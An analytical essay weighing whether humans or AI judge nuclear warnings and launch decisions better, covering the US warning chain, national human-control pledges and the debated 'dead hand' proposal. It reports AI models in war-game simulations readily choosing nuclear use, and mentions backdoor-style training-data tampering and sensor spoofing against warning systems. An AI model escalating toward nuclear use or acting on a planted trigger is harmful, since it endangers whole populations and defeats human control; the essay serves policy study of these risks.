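# Whether human experts judge nuclear risk and decide under uncertainty better than machines

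## The claim and the decisions it covers

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which a state receives warnings, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, lists the American system's functions as collecting information on threats, passing it to the President, advising on responses, sending the President's decision to the forces, and controlling the targeting of the weapons. Computers have done part of this work for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) could do more of it, and since 2022 most nuclear-armed states have publicly stated some limit on what they would hand over to it.

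The usual position is that a person should judge the warning and a person should decide. It often rests on the belief that people do these things better than machines. Agahi (2026) gives a typical version in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington. Agahi argues that AI may be effective at detecting a missile launch, but that working out whether the launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military context, which AI systems may lack. This is a claim about who is right more often, so in principle someone could test it, though how hard that would be depends greatly on the task.

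### Five tasks

Detecting an attack means deciding whether a bright spot on an infrared sensor or a return on a radar screen is a missile, and where it is heading. The correct answer becomes known within about half an hour. Test flights, space launches and past false alarms provide cases to learn from, though none was a real nuclear attack.

Interpreting an opponent's intentions is a different sort of problem. It means judging whether a mobilisation is an exercise, or whether a single missile is an accident, a signal or the start of something larger. The answer may stay in a closed archive for decades, and sometimes there is no answer yet because the opponent has not decided.

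A forecast of nuclear use gives a probability, such as the chance that some state uses a nuclear weapon in war within ten years. Such forecasts can in principle be scored against events, but nuclear weapons have been used in war only in August 1945, so there are very few events to score them against.

Choosing a response depends on values as well as facts. Two leaders could agree on every fact about an incoming attack and still disagree about whether to retaliate. No later discovery would show that one of them was wrong in the way it could show that an operator had misread a radar track.

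The comparison includes running a nuclear power plant safely, even though no one there is deciding about war, because operators and automatic protection systems have worked together in control rooms for decades. This gives a much longer record of people and automation under pressure than anything in nuclear warning. The comparison is limited because plant operators don't have to judge an adversary's intentions.

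The claim of human superiority usually concerns intentions and responses, and those are the tasks for which a score is hardest to come by.

### One warning, from sensor to President

The American warning sequence is the best documented. A long-range missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). The steps below must all fit within that flight time if the President wants the option of launching before the warheads land.

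A US satellite detects the hot plume of a rocket about one minute after launch, and the rocket burns for four to seven minutes, according to Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group. Detection involves no person, and the sensors automatically send their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command. In the Cold War arrangement that Air & Space Forces Magazine described, NORAD's command director then called the sensor sites to check the data while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference with the other command posts. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America.

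That was the first human judgement in the chain, and a person had only a few minutes to make it. By 2025, US Space Command had taken over the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses the sensor data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, kept responsibility for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. People and software still seem to divide the work in a similar way, though. Agahi describes today's systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and operators interpreting its output.

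The President decides next, and he has sole authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) repeats analysts' estimate that he would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and choose. No President has ever gone through this, so the time can only be estimated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, adds that his order would go out within minutes and that he could not take it back if the alarm turned out to be false.

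Launch crews carry out the last steps. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, explains that crews in the old Minuteman II system heard an alarm, received a coded message, verified it and opened a locked safe. The launch sequence took less than five minutes. A 1975 RAND report, included in the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), put the time from presidential decision to missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes.

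If the seven-minute figure still holds, rough subtraction suggests that a President would have to decide by about minute 23 if the missiles came from Russia, and by about minute 8 if they came from a nearby submarine. In the submarine case, detection, assessment and the conference call would also have to fit within those eight minutes.

Policy sets the deadline for deciding whether to launch, although physics fixes the missile's flight time. Defenders of the present arrangement point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that nothing obliges a President to launch on warning and that US forces can withstand a first attack. The sensitivity of the alarm is also a choice, made before any officer or program looks at a signal. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026) summarises a partly redacted STRATCOM instruction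 on missile warning, in which the doctrine for forces in a regional theatre accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time.

Much less is public about other countries. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that China and India have released little official information on how their systems work.

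### Which machine, and which human

"The machine" can mean at least three things in these debates. One is rule-based warning software, which reports a launch when a signal meets conditions that engineers wrote in advance, such as how bright it is, how long it lasts and what path it follows. The same input always gives the same output, and the software fails when it receives an input that its designers did not foresee. A system of this older type produced the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, which a duty officer judged to be false.

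Statistical models learn rules from labelled examples. Agahi mentions one that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Engineers can measure such a model's error rate on examples not used to train it. That rate reliably predicts the model's performance only while new cases resemble the old ones, and no training data contains a real nuclear attack.

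Large language models are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and can recommend actions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, repeating every prompt five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. Some of this variation arose because the researchers ran the models with some randomness and shuffled the answer options each time, but a radar program that inconsistent would not be put into service. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the study measures tendencies and consistency, not accuracy.

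Because of these differences, evidence about one kind of machine doesn't carry over to another, though calling them all "AI" makes it easy to assume it does. A false alarm from 1980s software is weak evidence about a classifier trained on many recorded launches. A low error rate for that classifier is no reason to trust a language model's advice on retaliation. And a language model's nuclear threats in an invented crisis are no evidence of how often warning software mistakes a satellite for a warhead.

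"The human" needs the same care, because it can refer to people with different tasks. Duty officers answer a narrow question in minutes, following a set procedure on equipment they train with. Intelligence analysts may have weeks, secret sources and colleagues to argue with, usually to judge intentions. Academic experts publish forecasts and arguments without time pressure or responsibility for the outcome. Political leaders make the final choice, but they reached office for reasons largely unrelated to skill at reading warnings. A finding about professors' forecasts is therefore weak evidence about how well a President would decide 15 minutes into a warning.

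No human in the warning sequence is really unaided. The officer at the console sees what the sensors and the software pass on. A comparison of "human" with "machine" on this task nearly always compares a machine alone with a person using one.

### What governments have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have committed in some form to human control, the requirement that a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. The main wordings below come from *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026 by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

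| State | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France, with the UK and US | August 2022 | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use |
| United States | October 2022, reaffirmed May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
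| China, with the US | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | 2024 | endorsed an international text on "human control and involvement"; later urged all nuclear-weapon states to accept the principle |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Russia | 2026 | human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |

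Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested the American sentence in mid-2021 and that Pentagon staff wondered why anyone would want AI to make such a decision. He thinks it went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the staff had bigger things to worry about. The Trump administration's version of May 2026 is close to the original but drops the phrase "all actions critical to", and it is hard to know whether anyone meant something by the omission.

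Washington then spent about two years seeking a matching statement from Beijing. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made it in Lima on 16 November 2024. The sentence quoted in the table comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that the Chinese summary included the same point. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two accounts of one meeting. A year later, China's white paper on arms control called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman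 reads this as a return to China's earlier, broader formula.

No one has settled what the promises require. The Pentagon's 2012 definition puts a human "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop the weapon. The nuclear-armed states share no such definition, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major ones on putting the principle into practice. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports the same lack of clarity. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", but Russia opposes using the phrase in international agreements because international law does not define it.

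These texts assign a decision to a person without addressing whether people judge better than machines. China's white paper uses the phrase "ultimate responsibility", and Russia told the United Nations that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. McGuire, who proposed the American wording, also thinks that AI "has to be throughout" nuclear command and control, because it will greatly help early warning and detection. A government could agree with every sentence in the table and still believe that software reads radar tracks better than any officer, since accountability, for example, can justify human control whoever is more accurate.

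Outside analysts sometimes make the stronger claim. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argued in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that bringing AI into nuclear operations will probably raise the risk of miscalculation, because people will lose effective control. This is a prediction about errors, so it needs evidence about them.

### What AI does in nuclear command and control now

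The public record is patchy, and the best-informed people have reasons not to say much. In a March 2026 statement that Kimball quotes, STRATCOM's commander said that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it analyse and interpret large streams of data. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, gave a less enthusiastic account to War on the Rocks in 2026. They said nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while it adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The nuclear example they gave was cybersecurity for command and control. The two accounts are compatible, because analysing data at a headquarters is very different from judging a missile warning.

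Other uses are peripheral to the warning sequence. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Saalman lists maintenance, diagnostics and stockpile management in the United States, where the national laboratories also use OpenAI's models. She also lists radars and early-warning platforms in China that appear to use AI for situational awareness and decision-making, and mainly the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles in India. She had to rely on technical, media and industry reports for much of this, so it is better evidence of where development is heading than of what is in service.

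None of these accounts includes a language model in the chain from the satellite to the President, but a model could still influence what he is told. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams points to AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, and asks how much human control remains if leaders depend on machine-written assessments.

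## The case that human judgement is better

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025) argues that machines cannot replicate "deductive and causal reasoning, contextual understanding, common sense, emotional awareness, and moral judgment". Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme and was the first director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He also calls people "highly fallible" and expects AI to match or exceed them in a growing share of national security work.

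Arms-control organisations and scholars of deterrence hold similar views. Daryl Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, welcomes a growing consensus that machines "must never supplant human judgment" in launching nuclear weapons. He worries that commanders under pressure will pick from options an algorithm has written and miss creative solutions. James Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, thought the algorithms of the time were too unpredictable, unexplainable, brittle and myopic to run unsupervised where safety is critical.

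Paul Scharre gave the fullest list of arguments for human judgement in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. He opposed the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decisions in nuclear command and control, and Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, defended it. Formal debates push people towards more extreme positions, and Scharre was more open to the technology in an earlier article with Michael Depp, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). They thought that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if militaries used it properly.

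Serving commanders tend to argue only that humans should stay in charge. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". In 2016 General Robin Rand, who ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of bombers carrying nuclear weapons, "I like the man in the loop". Like the governments' promises, these statements don't address whether people make fewer mistakes than machines.

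### Almost nothing to learn from

Scharre asked the debate audience what data anyone would use to train a machine for nuclear war, and answered, "Thankfully, we don't have one." He argues that machine-learning systems are weak at handling cases unlike their training data, as any nuclear crisis would be. He also assumes that people cope better with new cases.

Data from other kinds of crisis may be a poor substitute for data on nuclear ones. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that nuclear crises depend on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, so a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals. Scharre fears that a system could perform well through years of peace, earn its operators' trust, and then fail in the first real emergency.

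One objection is that people have no experience of nuclear war either. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), a news report on the debate, noted that the missing data is a problem for human analysts too. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a London defence institute, says nuclear theory has "a thin empirical base" made up of a few crises, some theoretical models and a limited number of war games.

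Scharre replies that people "can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't". An officer who has never seen a nuclear attack has seen equipment break, colleagues panic and politicians bluff, and can reason from that. This is a good argument against relying on a classifier trained only on missile tracks, but a weaker one against a language model, whose training text covers a great deal of human experience and includes much of what strategists have written about deterrence. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that nuclear strategists may now have a duty to write with these models in mind. Shanahan accepts that such writing will inform the models but still advises "great caution" with anything they produce about nuclear use, because the theory is based on so few real events.

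Scharre gave a better argument when Chris Andrews of the National Defense University asked what would change his mind. He said self-driving cars may already be safer than human drivers, partly because human drivers are so bad, but the cars improved by driving on real roads and having real accidents. A nuclear warning system can't practise in a real nuclear crisis, and nobody could tolerate the accidents. This argument is more about proof than ability. It explains why no one could show beforehand that a machine was safe enough, though a President's ability is just as unproven for the same reason.

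### Context from outside the sensors

In November 1979 a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer, which then reported an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. An AI that judged only from the combined sensor data would therefore almost certainly have called the attack real, however well it worked, and someone had to look outside that data to see the mistake.

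The argument holds only if the decisive fact sometimes lies outside the data, and people have that fact and think to use it. Many writers cite the Soviet alarm of 1983 as proof, because the duty officer doubted a new satellite system's report of only five missiles. Depp and Scharre give a more ordinary example, in which software correctly detects that a missile crew is fuelling its missile. If the screen reads "preparing to launch", the software has added a conclusion to what it detected, and whether that conclusion is right depends on what else is happening that day.

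But designers could give the machine more context. A warning system could receive the exercise schedule, and a rule that flags a warning of a very small attack as a possible false alarm would take a few lines of code. Agahi describes AI that would look for odd patterns in sensor readings to detect faulty equipment, or compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

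Defenders of human judgement argue that nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. Scharre said that an AI in the Soviet officer's place would have done "whatever it was trained to do". He is right about software that follows fixed rules. A system that could read schedules, news and maintenance reports as text would depend much less on a list made in advance, but it would still have to notice within minutes which of many facts mattered. Mineiro, who argued the other side, agreed that AI doesn't understand context and wanted to use it mainly to sort data and calculate flight paths.

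Context also includes what the opponent is thinking. Alvin Chew and Asha Hemrajani argue in *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, that deterrence depends on a deep understanding of psychology and that present AI cannot penetrate "the real intent of the deceptive human mind". Kenneth Payne, who ran crisis simulations with three leading language models, disagrees about how much AI understands. He writes in King's College London's *Shall we play a game* that the models "understand that strategy is psychology" and built up reputations in order to exploit them. However, the models were playing against each other, so the simulations didn't test whether they could read a human leader.

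People don't read opponents reliably either. In the 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and later in missiles. Neither lead existed, but the belief in them contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis (AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, 2026).

### Fear of the consequences

Scharre also said that an AI "will never feel sick to its stomach" about getting a nuclear decision wrong. Tong Zhao, a nuclear security scholar at Princeton, made a similar but more cautious point about Payne's simulations, in which the models showed little reluctance to use nuclear weapons. According to Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, he thought it possible that the problem "goes beyond the absence of emotion" and that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reported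 him as making the much stronger claim that models were unable to understand stakes in this way.

It is possible to know the death toll of a nuclear war without dreading it. Payne's models had received reminders of the devastation, so they are unlikely to have simply lacked the facts. The argument works only if dread improves the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* assumes that it does, and doubts that someone who feels neither real fear of nuclear war nor horror at its effects is well suited to decide whether to use the weapons. That standard would rule out some human leaders as well as machines.

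Fear can restrain a leader, but it can also make him strike sooner, because a leader who expects to lose his missiles within minutes has a reason to fire them first. Johnson's own article describes a fictional war over Taiwan in which AI advisers on both sides increase the alarm, and Chinese commanders attack because they are "fearful of an imminent disarming U.S. strike". The story isn't evidence of what would happen, but Johnson wrote it as a warning about AI, and human fear still causes much of the harm in it. The AI Frontiers commentary adds that people decide badly under stress and tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options that American officials considered during the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days, and the officials later dropped them.

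A defender of human judgement can reply that dread of nuclear war is different from fear of the enemy and gives a leader reason to wait. A leader with days to decide may be able to tell the two apart, which is one reason Messmer hopes that AI in early warning could give leaders more time. When there are only ten minutes, both fears affect the decision at once, and none of these writers shows which would have more influence.

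A machine might be cautious without being afraid if designers could reliably give it a bias towards de-escalation. In the RSIS commentary, Chew and Hemrajani recommend building such a bias into any language model for nuclear use, although they think that AI cannot comprehend nuclear war. But too strong a bias would lead the machine to dismiss a real attack, and a very frightened person would do the same.

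### Refusing an order

Chew and Hemrajani's example of human restraint is Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who in 1962 persuaded his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo at pursuing American ships. The argument is that orders and procedures are sometimes wrong, and that the people who must carry them out can sometimes tell, whereas a machine would proceed. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a leader's order to launch passes down a human chain of command in every known arrangement, and that chain also has the job of preventing an unauthorised launch. Each person in it might stop a terrible mistake.

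The case for human judgement is also a moral one. The same article gives wisdom, compassion and mercy a role in nuclear decisions. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on the ethics of AI in targeting, asserts that AI "currently cannot, and must not" replace judgement based on values. Unlike the factual claim that AI currently cannot do this, "must not" would still apply if the systems improved.

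However, the captain whom Arkhipov talked out of firing was also human, so the episode supports involving a second person in the decision at least as much as it supports using a person instead of a machine. And moral restraint did not prevent the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Refusal also causes a problem for the armed forces. Mineiro described the American requirement as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always be available to the President and must never go off by accident or without authority. A crew that might refuse a mistaken order might also refuse a valid one. People's ability to refuse therefore helps only if they refuse bad orders much more often than good ones, and nobody in the debate offered evidence about how often they do either. The best answer is probably that obeying a mistaken order is worse than refusing a valid one, since a commander can repeat an order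 that a crew has refused but can't recall a missile.

Software can block an action too. Kimball himself proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. The human advantage would then have to come from refusing for a reason that no designer foresaw. That advantage might also shrink in practice if, as Chew and Hemrajani expect, a person with AI support feels less pressure and so is more willing to launch.

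### Opaque reasoning and deliberate deception

Scharre noted that after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, people could work out what had gone wrong by examining the software's code and inputs. A neural network can't be checked this way because its answers depend on an enormous quantity of learned numbers rather than readable code, and even its designers often can't explain a particular output. Messmer argues that an operator in nuclear warning may therefore have neither the time nor the information to challenge a wrong answer.

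An enemy could exploit a machine's weaknesses. Scharre described false signals that fool a system, and tampering with training data so that the system works normally until someone uses a hidden weakness. Shanahan is concerned about errors spreading between models in connected systems. In September 2025, he wrote that even the most advanced language models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Newer models have since replaced those, so his description may be out of date, even if his concern about connected systems is not.

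People, like machines, are opaque and easy to deceive. Scharre conceded that the reason a person gives for an action may not be the real one, and that the person may not know the real one. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them. Shanahan expects adversaries to target leaders directly with fake audio and video.

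Scharre says that AI "thinks in very strange and alien ways", even when its output looks human. Colleagues can often guess where a tired or frightened general will go wrong, but they are much less able to predict where a neural network will. The United States already wants two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. As a possible safeguard, Depp and Scharre suggest that it could also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data to agree. This would help if one system had a flaw, but less if a deception were good enough to fool both.

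A completely opaque system could still judge warnings correctly more often than any officer. If there were a long record of real attacks and false alarms to test it on, a government could rely on the system's score and worry less about its reasons. Because there is no such record, the reasons are among the few things a government can check. The objection to opacity therefore rests mostly on the lack of data, and it is weaker for a task like tracking missiles, where engineers can count the errors.

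### Which premises could be tested

The factual claims about novelty, context and deception could be tested without a nuclear war. Researchers could build a replica of a warning system and feed it data from unfamiliar launches, faulty sensors, training tapes and deliberate spoofs, mixed with realistic simulated attacks. They could count how often officers, software, and officers using software correctly told attacks from false alarms. The software would need the same background information as the officers. A good score would not prove that officers or software would do as well in a real attack.

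The effect of fear is harder to test, because nobody in an exercise believes that millions of people are about to die. Researchers could study whether fear made leaders more careful or more hasty in past crises, but there have been few such crises, and the leaders' behaviour in each can be explained in several ways. Exercises could test more directly whether crews refuse flawed orders, by mixing those orders with valid ones without telling the crews which are which.

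Shanahan claims that machines "cannot" replicate certain human abilities. This covers every future machine, so one success could refute it but no number of failures could confirm it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is more cautious, treating it as uncertain whether only humans can truly show wisdom, compassion and mercy in the long term. Experiments cannot test the moral premises, such as the premise that only someone who can feel horror at nuclear war may rightly order one. If that is true, a lower error rate would not qualify a machine to do it.

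## The case that human superiority is not established

Some people who doubt that humans judge nuclear matters better than machines think that machines already do parts of the job better, or soon will. Others think that nobody knows, because nobody has made a proper comparison. If software does read radar tracks better than officers, that is a reason to use it, but the lack of a proper comparison is only a reason to make one.

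### What machines might do better

The case for machines is that they can combine more data than any officer, apply the same rule every time, and neither tire nor panic. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019), who opposes automated nuclear command, gives an example of the first advantage. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographs of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sets until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis was over. American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island without this evidence that warheads were there.

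Software could have matched the photographs without understanding Soviet intentions. But the analysts' problem was having more evidence than they could look at, not misjudging it. O'Brien adds that by 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5% of the data its sensors collected.

In the CSIS debate, Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI almost everywhere in nuclear command and control except in the authority to release weapons. She said that missile-warning sensors and the systems that assess an attack already use it. She argued that when software saves time in working out flight paths, the President has more time to think. She admitted that her position was "probably a little exaggerated" for the debate, and she didn't want AI to write the response options. Scharre replied that leaders might lose the extra minutes wondering whether to trust the algorithm.

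*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that several scholars think AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. That would be a real improvement in judgement, since making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more attacks. The paper also finds that nearly all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use.

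*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) considers AI for advice on escalation as well as for warning. Geist and Lohn held three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists for RAND, an American research organisation, and looked ahead to 2040. They thought that by then an AI might play at least parts of a military wargame better than any person, and that commanders would probably value its advice as highly as a human adviser's. They expected the danger to be greatest just after such a system first worked. Eventually, they thought, such systems would still make mistakes but would be "less error-prone than their human alternatives".

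Workshop participants disagreed about this forecast. Some would never have given an algorithm any role in a nuclear decision. Others thought judging escalation was such a broad problem that a machine would have to outperform people at nearly everything to outperform them at it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that delegating nuclear decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational. But they warn that AI might overlook things people grasp by intuition, and that it picks up human biases because it learns partly from human data. They cite Kenneth Payne's suggestion that a machine programmed to assume its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

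Some analysts want to use AI to study escalation before a crisis. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use language models this way. Leo Keay, who wrote the RUSI commentary, says that models could examine millions of scenarios where a human staff examines a handful. In his own simulations, the side that used nuclear weapons first was usually about to lose a regional war, but its survival as a state was not yet at stake. He reports similar results from exercises with people. However, he had given the model insights from wargames, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

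### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

None of these writers would let a machine launch nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* even says that no one has ever seriously proposed giving a computer that decision. The closest proposal is probably Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). The title refers to the Soviet system Perimeter, which could launch the country's remaining missiles if an attack had killed its leaders.

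Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were becoming harder to detect and quicker to arrive. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. A President might then have too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They saw serious drawbacks in three possible solutions: building forces that could survive a first strike, striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and basing missiles close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure.

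Their fourth option was an AI system. The President would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, pick the appropriate response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin said that AI can weigh options "in a thoroughly unemotional manner", but they claimed little for its judgement. They called it "no panacea" and thought it might ease the time problem "to a small degree". They said their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose. If a President truly had no time to decide, the machine would only need to do better than no decision at all, which is a much lower standard than judging better than he would.

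Critics responded quickly. In *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) wrote that the two men wanted to give AI "control over the launch button". O'Brien disputed that time was short. He wrote that Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it gives more warning, and that Russia's nuclear torpedo can't reach an air base in Nebraska. He added that Washington has been exposed to submarine-launched cruise missiles for decades, and that the government can deal with this threat by dispersing its leaders and using mobile command posts. If he is right, there is still time for a human decision, and the machine has to meet the higher standard.

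Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They quoted two critics, Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who had found calls for an automated system too vague, and gave more detail. Soon after taking office, the President would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the President the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a choice and authorise the response itself. A President could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, in the hope of deterring a strike. Several algorithms of different design would perform each function, and a person would step in if their results differed. Lowther and McGiffin said they opposed using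 general AI for any of this.

They also pointed out that the President takes no part in the regular nuclear command exercises, and so would face a real attack without practice. The revised proposal is therefore mainly a claim that a President judges better in peacetime than in ten minutes under attack. This seems plausible, but a choice made in peacetime can't take account of what happens in the crisis, such as a message from the other side that the launch was an accident.

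The machine would still have to judge whether an attack was real and which scenario it resembled. Requiring several algorithms to agree would not help if they all received the same bad data. Given the training tape of 1979, they would probably all have reported an attack, and because they agreed, the system would not have referred the decision to a person. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. That is hard to accept for automatic mode, because once the President has fixed the responses, the machine makes the only remaining decision, which is whether the attack is real.

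### The argument from missing evidence

Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, told his guests that he didn't know how much better it made him feel that a human being would make the final decision. He wasn't claiming that a computer would do it well. Spelled out, the argument behind this sort of doubt has three premises:

1. Most nuclear decisions have no ground truth, meaning a correct answer against which anyone could score a judgement.
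2. People and machines have rarely faced the same test.
3. Confidence in people therefore rests on habit and a few stories, which are too little to support a general claim.

The conclusion is that nobody has established that people judge better than machines. Many of the writers who supply the premises support human control and don't draw this conclusion.

The strongest support for the premise about ground truth comes from *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022), which classes nuclear weapons policy as a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory. The people involved in a wicked problem can't agree on what it is, its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and no final test shows whether a solution worked. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) adds that there is "zero actual data" on which signs reliably come before a pre-emptive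 nuclear attack. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, people can recognise a machine's bad output only if they have some ground truth to test it against. They also need ground truth to recognise bad advice from a general.

Test flights and space launches do supply correct answers about launch detection, so the premise is wrong there. But every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking at the screen would have a perfect score, as would a program that always printed "no attack". The record therefore provides some evidence about who raises or believes false alarms, but none about who would miss a real attack.

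*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) says that earlier work on how AI might reason in a nuclear crisis had to theorise because there were no data on decisions that AI systems had actually made. Its simulations supply some, but such tests often have no human players for comparison. If Presidents don't take part in exercises, there are also no scores for the people whose decisions matter. Even O'Brien, who is sure that a computer should never make a strategic decision, says it is "an open question" how a human would handle a crisis in which sensors were failing.

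Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* builds its case on three episodes: the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and a NATO exercise later that year. It argues that in each, a person showed better sense than the doctrine of the day. This doesn't establish that a person would do better than a machine with the same information. Brookings also calls it imprudent to assume that people will always show restraint, and Unal and colleagues note that experts still dispute whether some famous close calls were close at all.

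In 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours. During that time a crew flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing. Scharre cited this at the CSIS debate as a reason not to trust the military with AI, but Chris Andrews, the discussant, thought such mishaps showed that people needed some automated help.

However, confidence in human judgement also rests on general arguments that don't depend on anecdotes, though these may be wrong. Scharre, for example, claims that people adapt to new situations and AI can't.

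Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need a fourth, that only a scored comparison could establish who judges better. That premise is too strict, because knowing how a judge works can be enough. Nobody needs to test generals against ten-year-olds to know that generals judge missile warnings better. Similarly, an officer who knows that an exercise is under way has an obvious advantage over software that has only the sensor data.

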